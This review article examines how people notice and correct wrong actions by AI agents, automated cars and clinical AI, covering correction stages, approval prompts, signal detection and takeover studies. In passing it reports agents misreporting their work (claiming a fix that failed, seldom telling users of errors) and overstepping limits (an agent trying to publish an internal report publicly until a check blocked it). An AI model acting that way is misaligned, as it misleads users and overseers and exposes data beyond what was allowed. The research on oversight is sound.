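# How Humans Detect and Correct Wrong AI Actions: Designs, Interaction Protocols and Evidence

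## What it means for a human to start the correction

Human-initiated correction begins when a person, unprompted, judges that an AI system is doing something wrong and steps in to change it. It applies to systems that act on their own for a while, such as software that buys things or edits code for a user, robots that handle objects, and cars that steer themselves. It differs from correction in which the system pauses and asks the user a question, though many products now offer both.

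Suppose a woman asks a web agent, a program that operates a browser for her, to buy two tickets to a maritime museum for Saturday the 14th. The agent clicks the 15th in the museum's online calendar, puts two tickets in the basket and goes to the payment page. The woman has been watching and sees the wrong date in the order summary. She presses pause, changes the date herself and presses resume, and the agent pays for the right day.

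### The course of a correction

The episode has seven stages, though she would hardly tell them apart. She has to *notice* the date. She has to *judge* whether to step in, since the agent might be about to fix the date itself, and a false alarm (an intervention against an action that was right) also takes time. She *signals* by pressing a button, as a driver would by turning the wheel. The system *stops*, which is separate from the signal because a click already on its way to the museum's server may still go through. She *corrects* the order. She *hands back* control by pressing resume. The system may then *learn*, if someone records what she did and trains the agent on it. A failure at any stage can make the others useless. For example, even the best pause button doesn't help a user who never looks at the order summary.

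Real corrections often skip stages. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, includes a case in which the agent reported a successful fix, but the user found the feature still broken and sent a screenshot. The agent had already finished, so the user had nothing to stop. A person also doesn't have to hand control back to the agent after correcting it. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people who each did 20 web tasks with an agent. They measured the "handback rate", the share of interventions after which the agent took at least one more action. This measure is slightly blunt because a person whose correction completes the task counts as having kept control, even though no work remained to hand back.

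Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an *agent* as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. A *policy* is the rule an actor uses to choose its next action. In Guo and colleagues' notation, the agent's policy takes the current observation (a screenshot and a text description of the page's structure) and the history of earlier steps, and returns an action. The person also has a policy. A variable y is 1 at each step where the person intervenes and 0 elsewhere, so a takeover is a stretch of steps in which the human policy chooses the actions instead of the agent's.

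The *trace* is the record of steps, reasons and screenshots that the agent shows its user. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that displays each step of the agent's plan as a banner containing the agent's actions, next to a live view of the browser. The banner folds up once the step is complete, which keeps the screen readable but also hides any mistake the agent made in that step.

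An action is *reversible* if someone can restore the earlier state with little effort or expense. Choosing the 15th is reversible until payment, and after that it depends on the museum's refund rules. Magentic-UI labels every type of action in advance as always irreversible (uploading a file), never irreversible (scrolling) or maybe irreversible (clicking a button), and a second language model examines each "maybe" action before it runs. Anthropic had Claude classify actions taken through its public API and estimated that only 0.8% appear irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That estimate counts every action equally, so a long run of small file edits affects the percentage far more than one irreversible email.

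### Who starts the exchange

Three arrangements are possible. In the first, the system keeps working until a human interrupts it. In the second, the system sends the human a question, a call for help or an approval prompt, which is a request for permission before one particular action. The third combines the two.

Magentic-UI belongs to the combined type. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of an employee who uses the system to book a shuttle to work. She interrupts to pick a different seat in the agent's own browser, and later the system asks her to enter payment details and approve the booking. The system is instructed to do its best with the other agents before asking the user for help. The designers acknowledge that they based this rule on informal use because they had no ground truth about when to interrupt a person. The system may therefore misjudge when to ask for help, so users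 need to be able to interrupt it themselves in those cases.

Researchers commonly classify interactions by who starts them. *Unpacking Human-AI interactions* (Tsiakas and Murray-Rust, 2024) describes three paradigms. In intermittent interaction, the user starts each turn; in continuous interaction, the system responds to a stream of implicit input and the user accepts or ignores the result; and in proactive interaction, the AI starts. Correction fits this scheme awkwardly, because a user who stops a running agent started the exchange with her original request but is now reacting to what the agent has done since.

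An approval prompt lets a person say no to an action, but it only superficially resembles a correction that the person starts. Whoever designs the prompts chooses which actions trigger one. A well-behaved ticket agent would not ask before clicking a calendar date, because the click looks harmless. It would ask before paying, and a user who checks the amount and the payee might reasonably approve a purchase for the wrong day. The two also differ when the user is away, because an agent that waits for approval does nothing while an interruptible agent carries on.

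Most importantly, a prompt gives people a chance to judge an action but doesn't ensure that they do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts concern safe commands, so the percentage alone proves little. In a controlled test, however, 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt with a plainly dangerous command planted in it, and 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, and the testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. Even allowing generously for that, the test shows that people can answer a question about an action without noticing what is wrong with it.

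It is less clear who started the correction in one case, when the system asks the woman to approve the payment and she replies that the tickets are for the wrong day. The system began the exchange, and its request made her look at the screen, but it asked only about the payment, and she noticed the wrong date and objected to it herself.

Not every interruption corrects something. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 human interruptions of its coding agent by reason. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. But 7% came from people who already had enough help to go on alone, and another 7% from people who wanted to take the next step themselves. Counting interruptions therefore overstates the number of errors that users caught.

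### Wrong, unwanted and harmful actions

A *wrong* action departs from the instruction as the user gave it, for example by using the 15th instead of the 14th. In one *SWE-chat* case, a user asked for changes to a README, the text file that introduces a software project, and the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the original request word for word, which is good evidence that the request was already complete. Anyone with both the instruction and the trace could find such an error, including a colleague or a second AI model.

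An *unwanted* action follows the instruction but is not what the user would have chosen, because the instruction was incomplete. For example, the agent books the correct Saturday at ten in the morning, but the friend who is coming along arrives by train at noon. Participants in the study by Guo and colleagues reported that they often left preferences unstated, such as the brand of toothpaste to buy, until they saw the agent going against them. Guo and colleagues group these cases with ones where the agent ignored a stated limit, such as shoes under 100 dollars. The two are better kept apart, because only a stated limit can be checked against the instruction.

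That difference explains why only the user can recognise some unwanted actions. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone, separates facts about a user that an agent can infer from past activity from "ask-only" facts, which no history contains. An agent with access to the woman's calendar might find the noon train there. If her friend mentioned it over breakfast, the agent would have no record of it, and a reviewer reading the trace could not tell that ten o'clock was a mistake. Past behaviour can also mislead, so *iPrefBench* includes tasks in which the present instruction overrides the user's old habits.

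In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) roughly measured the gap. They took 165 web tasks, removed a necessary detail from each request, let an agent start, and supplied the detail about 60% of the way through the run. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of their six models, reached the intended result in 91 tasks when it received the detail and in 22 when it did not. The difference is partly due to the study's design, because they kept only details that changed the correct answer. It measures how much such an omission matters when it happens, not how often real users make one. The 22 successes show that an agent can satisfy a wish that nobody expressed, though *iPrefBench* cautions that a correct outcome may be a lucky guess.

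The same experiments include requests that are mistaken from the start, which the user later revises. If the woman had typed the 15th when she meant the 14th, the agent would have followed her instruction perfectly, and only she could have found her mistake. Automatic scoring is of limited help with unwanted actions in general. *AM-Bench* (2026), which varies how much information a task description contains, separates task completion from adherence to the constraints the user intended, because an agent can finish the task and still violate them. For example, a check that two tickets were bought would pass even if the agent had booked the morning slot.

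A *harmful* action damages someone or something, whether or not the user wanted it. When Anthropic reviewed sessions that its safety systems had flagged, it had a model grade each one on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured severity. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Both scales are necessary because an agent can do something unwanted that causes little harm, such as buying museum tickets for the wrong day, or something destructive that the user requested and so will not interrupt.

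Incomplete instructions can lead to harm. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on 69 families of software operations tasks drawn from real incidents, where a vague order to clean something up can delete the wrong thing. The researchers varied how clear the intent was, how precisely the instruction identified its target, and how far the damage from a mistake could spread, while keeping the safe action the same. Unclear targets accounted for most of the cases in which agents acted on the wrong object. Cues about how far damage could spread had only a weak effect, so agents cannot be relied on to take more care when a mistake would be more harmful. Users are not always the best judges of such cases either. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked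 the attempt. A user who cared only about getting the report delivered might have allowed it, but a security engineer would not have.

### Mixed initiative and hybrid intelligence

The idea that both person and machine should be able to start an exchange is older than language models. In 1999, human–computer interaction researchers were divided between those who wanted software to act for users and those who wanted to give users better tools for acting themselves. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* argued for combining the two approaches and offered twelve principles for doing so. Several could serve as requirements for correctable agents: the system should ask when it is unsure of the user's intention and the answer is worth the interruption, users should be able to start and stop the automation directly and refine its results, and the system should keep learning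 by observing users.

His test case was LookOut, a program that read the email open on a user's screen and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save. When it could not determine the day, it showed the whole week, because he reasoned that doing less, but doing it correctly, would leave the user less to undo.

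Horvitz also gave a rule for when such a program should act, ask or do nothing. Let p be the probability that the user has a certain goal G, given the evidence. Acting (A) has a utility u(A,G) if the user has the goal and u(A,¬G) if not, so its expected utility is

p · u(A,G) + (1 − p) · u(A,¬G).

Doing nothing (¬A) has an expected utility of the same form, p · u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) · u(¬A,¬G). Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the threshold above which action is better:

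p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)]).

The numerator is the loss from acting when the user did not want it. The second bracket in the denominator is the loss from failing to act when the user did. Asking is a third option, usually better than an unwanted action and worse than a wanted one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that acting has a utility of 1 when the goal is present and 0 when it is absent, doing nothing has 0.2 and 0.8, and asking has 0.8 and 0.6. The program should then do nothing when p is below 0.25, ask when it is between 0.25 and 0.75, and act when it is above 0.75.

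The rule contains the best argument for human-initiated correction, although Horvitz does not put it this way. The decision depends on p, which is the system's own estimate. If the ticket agent misreads the calendar and puts the probability that the woman wants the 15th at 0.95, it is well past the point where it would ask, and no adjustment short of asking about nearly everything would make it pause. The system asks only when it is uncertain, so a person has to start the correction when it is confident and wrong. Horvitz's provision for direct termination covers that case, and he justified it by arguing that a system working under uncertainty will sometimes choose badly.

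*Directions in Hybrid Intelligence* (Kamar, 2016) reviews machine learning work on hybrid intelligence, Kamar's term for systems that combine human and machine abilities. In most of this work, the machine asks for help and people respond. One program, CrowdSynth, decided for each image whether another volunteer's opinion on the shape of a galaxy was worth collecting. It matched the best accuracy of the original project with 47% of the workers.

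Kamar thought that having people help only when the machine asks was too limiting for critical uses. Her example was the driver of a semi-autonomous car, who has to watch the machine's decisions continuously and correct them without being asked, to prevent accidents. She concluded that people should be partners as well as helpers, which would require machines to reason about how to support their human teammates in addition to doing their own part. She comes close to identifying a problem with this example elsewhere in the paper, when she objects to training methods that require a human teacher to watch a learning agent constantly. She says these methods demand an unrealistic amount of attention, but the driver has to do nearly the same thing.

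## When stepping in helps: error rates, false alarms and time

Every correction takes attention from Kamar's driver and from the woman who watches her agent buy museum tickets. She may watch a hundred correct clicks before a wrong one, and she may stop the agent when it has done nothing wrong. Whether her watching is worthwhile depends on how often the agent errs, how well she can tell wrong actions from right ones, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and how long she has to act.

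### Telling wrong actions from right ones

Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to separate how well an observer perceives something from how readily the observer reports it. Here, the theory assumes that every action gives the supervisor a weak or strong impression that it is wrong. Wrong actions give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap, because a correct click can look odd and a wrong date can look much like the right one. The supervisor sets a threshold and objects to any action whose impression exceeds it. The catch rate h is the share of wrong actions the supervisor objects to, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of right actions the supervisor objects to.

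*Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two average impressions, measured in standard deviations. If both groups follow normal curves of equal width,

d′ = z(h) − z(f),

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations from the centre of a normal curve. The position of the threshold is c = −[z(h) + z(f)] / 2. It is zero when the threshold lies halfway between the two averages, and positive when the supervisor wants more evidence before objecting.

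Suppose a supervisor catches 60% of wrong actions and objects to 5% of right ones. Her sensitivity (d′) is about 1.9 and her response bias (c) is about 0.7, which means she is fairly reluctant to object. If her employer tells her to be stricter and her sensitivity stays the same, she may catch 80% of wrong actions, but she will then object to about 14.5% of right ones. A catch rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers instead of people, makes the same point about accuracy scores. They can change because the overseer detects errors better or because it objects more readily, and a designer should respond to these in opposite ways.

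In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed applying the theory to people who oversee AI. They argue that oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, and that features of the task, the system and the person can affect either sensitivity or the tendency to report. They count unfair outputs as errors too, so someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Unwanted actions raise a similar difficulty, because when only the user can recognise one, as with the ten o'clock museum slot, a colleague's sensitivity to it is close to zero however carefully he looks.

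### What watching is worth

The expected net benefit of supervising one action is

e·h·r·L − (1 − e)·f·C − m.

Here e is the error rate, r the chance that a correction works, L the loss avoided when it does, C the cost of a false alarm, and m the cost of watching.

In an illustrative run of 1,000 actions with e = 2%, h = 60% and f = 5%, the agent makes 20 errors, of which the supervisor catches 12 and misses 8. She also objects to 49 of the 980 correct actions, so only about one in five of her objections is justified.

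This may be close to the best supervision she can provide, even though it sounds poor. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an uncorrected error takes 30 minutes to sort out later, a correction works nine times in ten, a false alarm takes two minutes, and watching takes six seconds per action. Caught errors save 324 minutes, while false alarms take 98 and watching takes 100, for a net saving of 126 minutes. An objection is worth making when the chance that the action is wrong, given what she can see, exceeds C / (C + r·L), where C is the time a false alarm takes, r is the chance that a correction works, and L is the time an uncorrected error takes to sort out. Here that threshold is about 7%. The rule is Horvitz's threshold for when a program should act, applied to a person instead.

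For a long task, the chance that any error survives may matter more than the average. With a 2% error rate per step and no supervision, that chance is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, over 50 independent steps. If the supervisor fixes every error she catches, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.8% per step and the chance that any survives falls to about 33%. This roughly halves the risk but adds two or three needless interruptions per task.

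A better agent changes the result considerably. The table keeps everything else the same and lowers the error rate to 0.1%.

| Illustrative case | e = 2% | e = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 actions | 20 | 1 |
| Errors caught, on average | 12 | 0.6 |
| Right actions objected to | 49 | 50 |
| Share of objections that are justified | 20% | 1.2% |
| Chance of an error in 50 steps, unsupervised | 64% | 4.9% |
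| Chance of an uncorrected error in 50 steps, supervised | 33% | 2.0% |
| Net benefit over 1,000 actions | +126 minutes | −184 minutes |

The supervisor has as many right actions to misjudge as before, but only one error to catch. Raising her threshold for objecting would remove most of the false alarms, but supervision would still take more time than it saves. Even a perfect supervisor, who caught the error and never objected to anything else, would spend 100 minutes watching to save 27. At the original catch and false-alarm rates, supervision saves time overall only if an uncorrected error wastes more than about six hours. The real result is probably worse, because people find it hard to stay alert for rare events.

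However, L is an average, and some actions can do far more harm than others. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions are irreversible, which would be eight in this run of 1,000. Checking only those eight takes under a minute. It also catches some earlier errors that are still visible by then, such as the wrong date in the order summary. As agents improve, it makes more sense to choose which actions to watch than to watch them all.

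A false alarm may also disrupt the agent's later work, which the two-minute figure doesn't include. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to watch other agents and interrupt when it predicted failure, either by undoing the last action or by adding a warning. The model told failing runs from successful ones well, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet its interruptions lowered one agent's success rate on a set of research questions from 64% to 38.5% at best. Nearly all the damage came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded straight away. A single interruption often made it abandon a correct answer and start searching unnecessarily.

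They explain the result with a formula of the same form as the net-benefit formula. If p is the share of runs that fail without help, a the share of those that interruption rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it spoils, the success rate changes by p·a − (1 − p)·d. Interruption therefore helps only when p exceeds d / (a + d). In a pilot with simulated household tasks, interruption rescued about 12% of failing runs and spoiled about 56% of successful ones, so the break-even failure rate was 82%. Without help, the agent failed 89% of the time, so there were few successful runs to spoil, and interruption raised its success rate by 2.8 percentage points in the full test.

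A person would probably do less harm than this, because the woman can say that she wants the 14th, while the warnings included nothing about what to do instead. But extra words alone aren't enough. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the generic warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, the most fragile agent dropped further, to 24.7%.

### The time window

To correct an error, the supervisor must also notice it, decide what to do and act before its effect becomes irreversible. An error she notices too late counts as a miss.

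The time available to correct a wrong action depends on the action and on whether it can be undone. If a car is drifting sideways at half a metre per second with a metre to spare, the driver has two seconds, and someone looking at a phone will spend most of that time looking up. The steering wheel helps by letting the driver object and correct in one movement. A web purchase allows more time. Perhaps half a minute passes between the agent clicking the 15th and paying, and the museum's refund rules may allow a later correction for more money. With a file deletion, there may be no time to step in after the command starts, because the computer can finish before the user has read the line. The user has to read the command before it runs or recover the file afterwards. If the system keeps deleted files in a bin for 30 days, the deletion is easier to correct than the purchase.

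A supervisor can usually start responding to an error only some time after it occurs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as a search for cues, during which evidence builds up until it justifies intervening. The cues have to be available, and the supervisor has to notice them and interpret them correctly. If the calendar doesn't highlight the chosen date, the first cue is the order summary, which appears when most of the time to intervene has passed. Waiting for another cue lets the supervisor judge more reliably whether the action is wrong, but leaves her less time to intervene.

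Some errors can no longer be fixed once the agent has made them. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested agents in simulated environments with stored data, such as phone accounts and personal apps. The researchers checked 30 runs, state by state, to see whether a fix was still possible. In nine runs they could establish exactly when the window for correction closed, and each time it closed at the erroneous action. In 14 others the error was still fixable when the run ended. The sample is small and the software was simulated, but the results suggest that a faster stop button would often make no difference, because some errors have to be prevented and others can still be fixed later.

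### Letting the agent repair its own error

When there is time, the supervisor can also wait to see whether the agent fixes the problem. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied how often that works, using 1,259 recorded runs from two sources: desktop tasks, such as editing spreadsheets and browsing, by agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, and web tasks by an agent built on GPT-5. Two language models independently marked the errors, and three researchers checked every mark. An error counted as repaired only if the record showed that the problem was gone.

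The runs contained 1,403 errors, and the agents repaired 725 of them without help. They repaired 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. These figures are hard to compare because the agents differed and the web recordings had no screenshots, which may have hidden some repairs. Among the desktop agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. Most of that gap remained on tasks where all three agents had made errors, so easier tasks probably don't explain it.

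In one run, an agent looking for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed the airport code there. It recognised the problem a step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that. A user who took over immediately would have saved a few steps. Repairs were typically about this quick, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though the slowest took 78. The medians cover only errors that the agent repaired, so a user can't tell from them how long to wait before correcting an error that the agent would never repair.

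The case for waiting is that a repair by the agent saves the person's effort and avoids the risk of derailing the run. A simple rule shows how far this goes. Let s be the chance that the agent repairs the error itself, k the cost of correcting it now, w the cost of the delay if it does not, and g the chance that the window closes while the supervisor waits. If her correction would certainly work, waiting is better when

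s·k > (1 − s)·[w + g·(L − k)].

Suppose a correction takes two minutes, waiting adds half a minute to it, and an uncorrected error wastes 30 minutes. At the desktop repair rate of 54.8%, waiting is better as long as the chance of being too late to correct the error is below about 7%. At the web rate of 32.8%, the limit is under 2%. The user should therefore let the agent try to fix a mistake in a form field but stop it immediately on the payment page, even if it repairs both kinds of error equally often.

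The average repair rate may also be a poor guide to whether an agent will fix a particular error. Dokme and colleagues found far less recovery when they saved 129 situations just after an agent's error and had 12 models continue from there. Without help, the best model, GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 21% of the errors it faced, and in 16% it also finished the task and met the other requirements, such as telling the user. Across all models the figure was 2%. Part of the difference comes from the test, since most models continued from a history that another model had produced, and the researchers could demonstrate a fix for only 57 of the errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) also reports low recovery in ordinary runs, though for a small model, Qwen3-8B, which later repaired 18.74% of its wrong steps, as judged by another language model.

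The kind of error probably explains much of the rest. When an agent types an airport code into the address bar, it gets the wrong page and sees that in the next screenshot. The errors that Dokme and colleagues selected had changed stored data, often without any sign of trouble. For example, when an agent turned on roaming for the wrong phone line, the system reported success. Waiting for the agent to correct itself makes sense when its next observation is likely to expose the mistake, but much less so when everything appears to have worked. The museum's calendar accepts both the 14th and the 15th, so the woman has little reason to expect the agent to fix the date.

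She can't rely on the agent to tell her about an error, either. When they weren't given a repair plan, 11 of the 12 models mentioned the error to the simulated customer in at most 6% of their phone and banking runs, while GPT-6.1-sol did so in 74%.

A program might advise a user when to wait, but the predictor that Duan and colleagues built is only moderately reliable. Given the location of an error and up to five steps of context, it missed between 25% and 41% of the errors that the agent never repaired, depending on the agent. They didn't test any interventions, so we can't tell from their data whether stepping in would have produced better results. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 18.0% where they repaired some and 20.6% where they repaired none. The 60.0% may be partly due to easier tasks. Even so, seeing an agent fix one mistake isn't good evidence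 that it will complete the task.

### Assumptions that fail in practice

The figures of 64% and 33% are calculated as if every step had the same chance of error, regardless of earlier errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that language models, including larger ones, become more likely to err after seeing their own earlier errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. The error rate also depends on what the step involves. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a counter that the model wrote down and increased by one each time stayed accurate, whereas a running sum in earlier work had failed because each step needed a lookup and a two-digit addition. If one error makes others more likely, catching the first helps more than the formula implies, and a supervisor who sees an error should watch the following steps more closely.

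The catch rate isn't fixed either. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted from documents. What they learned beforehand and how the screen presented the information both significantly changed how well they detected errors. An average catch rate can also hide a type of error that the supervisor never catches. A supervisor who catches 60% of errors overall might notice every wrong date and no wrong file permissions, so her supervision would give no protection on tasks where the permissions are wrong. Her misses will then come in groups, because whatever made her overlook the first permission error will make her overlook the next.

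Finally, the person can get the correction wrong. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can introduce inaccuracies and biases. In the formula, a failed correction does no harm, but the woman might change the date and accidentally select four tickets. If a bad correction does damage B, the benefit falls by a further e·h·(1 − r)·B.

The value of r also depends on how much the person tells the agent. Across the models that Dokme and colleagues tested, telling the agent that something was wrong left the correction rate at 2%, and so did telling it exactly where the error was. Describing the error and explaining how to repair it raised the rate to 11%. A user who objects without explaining may therefore achieve little unless she makes the change herself. Even when the test software applied the right correction and let the agents continue, they undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs,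 so a supervisor who has fixed an error still has to check that it stays fixed.

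## When professionals notice that an automated system is wrong

The worked example assumed that the supervisor caught 60% of wrong actions. Measured rates vary widely. In one experiment, inexperienced radiologists rated only about a fifth of mammograms correctly when the computer's suggestion was wrong. Call workers at an American child-welfare hotline, by contrast, sent the most serious cases for investigation about as often when the computer had scored them far too low as when it had scored them correctly. Both groups had professional training, so training alone doesn't explain the difference.

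### Why people miss errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of mistake it produces. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a pilot misses a falling fuel gauge because no alarm sounded. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a faulty warning.

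In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a set of gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some students also had a computer aid that announced important readings. The gauges were always accurate, and the aid usually was. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event more often than students who had only the gauges. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when the gauges plainly contradicted it.

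Professionals also tend to follow wrong suggestions from automated systems. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of this effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of these images wrong. An error rate of 12 in 40 is high, and readers might have trusted the suggestions even more if fewer had been wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey's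 2010 review of earlier experiments, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found automation bias in experts as well as novices. They thought that training and instructions could not prevent it.

People also get worse at monitoring the longer they do it. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps, and to press a key whenever it made a double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour, even though the steps were no harder to see. This decline may start sooner in cars. A commentary on a fatal crash on the website Visual Expert cites research in which even fairly short sessions of monitoring a highly automated vehicle reduced vigilance and slowed responses.

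Even an alert observer misses rare targets more often than common ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on luggage screening. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Later experiments by Wolfe's group traced most of the effect to a higher threshold for reporting a target, while the searchers' ability to see it stayed about the same.

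Suppose the woman watching the ticket agent keeps her sensitivity of 1.9 but becomes so reluctant to object that she catches only 40% of wrong actions. She will then object to about 1.6% of right actions instead of 5%, which means about 34 fewer false alarms in the run of 1,000. Her reluctance may be sensible when errors are rare and minor, but it is terrible when a rare error kills someone.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), people are worse at detecting failures in automated systems that seldom fail.

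Loss of skill happens more slowly. Bainbridge described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, which in practice means the abnormal situations. But an operator who no longer runs the process by hand loses practice, and one who has only been watching may not know what state the plant is in when something fails and she has to take over.

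Bainbridge did not test her argument experimentally, but Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported a similar effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that helps doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The comparison was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may account for part of the drop.

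### Taking over a moving car

Driving researchers can time a correction precisely because a simulator records when the hazard appeared and when the driver acted. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. It defined takeover time as the time from a critical event or takeover request to the driver's first braking, steering or button press.

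Published average takeover times range from 0.87 seconds, for braking at a conspicuous red stop sign, to 19.8 seconds, for drivers who had a 60-second countdown. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found a mean of 2.96 seconds across 87 takeover times. A single average is not very informative because takeover time depends partly on how much time drivers have. In the earlier review, drivers with three seconds to act took 1.14 seconds on average, and drivers with seven seconds took 3.04. The slower drivers may have been just as able to react quickly but may have looked around before acting, which is often wise.

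Using three methods of analysis, Zhang and colleagues found the same influences on how quickly drivers took over from automation. Drivers were faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment. They were slower when they held a device such as a phone, did another visual task, or had no sound or vibration to alert them. Age had no consistent effect.

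The alert matters most for human-initiated correction, because drivers who must notice the car's mistake themselves don't get one. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates alerts with 64.7% shorter takeover times. If that percentage held for every driver, someone who took three seconds with an alert would need about eight and a half without one. Many of the reassuring averages in this literature come from people responding to a request from the system.

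In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a lecture on these findings, Martens and Zhang (2020) warned that some drivers could take much longer than the mean to take over, and that collisions come from those outliers. Their analysis measured how quickly drivers acted, not how well they then drove. The participants also knew they were in an experiment, and nearly all of them sat in a simulator.

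On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour on a public road in Tempe, Arizona, when a woman began to push a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car's operator had no alert. The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it never predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second at that point, to avoid braking for false alarms and to let the operator take control. By the end of that second, the crash was unavoidable, and the software was not programmed to brake just to reduce the force of the impact.

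NTSB investigators found from video and phone records that the operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme throughout. She looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up about one second before impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck and killed the pedestrian.

Investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to see the pedestrian and respond. The road curved until 3.9 seconds before impact, and an operator would then have had to brake within 1.9 seconds to stop in time. In Eriksson and Stanton's review, drivers with four seconds to act took 2.05 seconds on average to respond. So even an attentive operator might have hit the pedestrian, but at a much lower speed. The actual operator looked back at the road only in the last second, so she had almost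 no chance to stop or slow down much.

All the causes of missed errors had had time to affect the Uber operator. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times. Five months earlier, the company had removed the second person from each car, who used to record unusual events, and added that job to the operator's duties. Managers rarely checked the videos from the cameras that faced the operators, and mostly did so after someone had reported an infraction. Those checks still found 18 operators who had broken the rule against phones in under a year.

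The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor supervision and weak safety culture as contributing factors. Visual Expert calls this conclusion highly surprising because the investigators had accepted that people monitor automation badly. The objection has some force, since if nearly anyone's attention would lapse in that seat, blaming the operator doesn't make the next car safer. But Mackworth's observers missed signals while they were trying to see them, which is different from streaming a programme for a whole trip. Uber later addressed both kinds of inattention by putting the second person back in the car and installing a camera system that alerts the operator and reports to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

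### Doctors with faulty advice

A doctor with an AI recommendation usually has more time than a driver and can examine the patient herself. She might also learn from what happens to her patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments with 223 physicians, recruited online, to test whether doctors learn this way.

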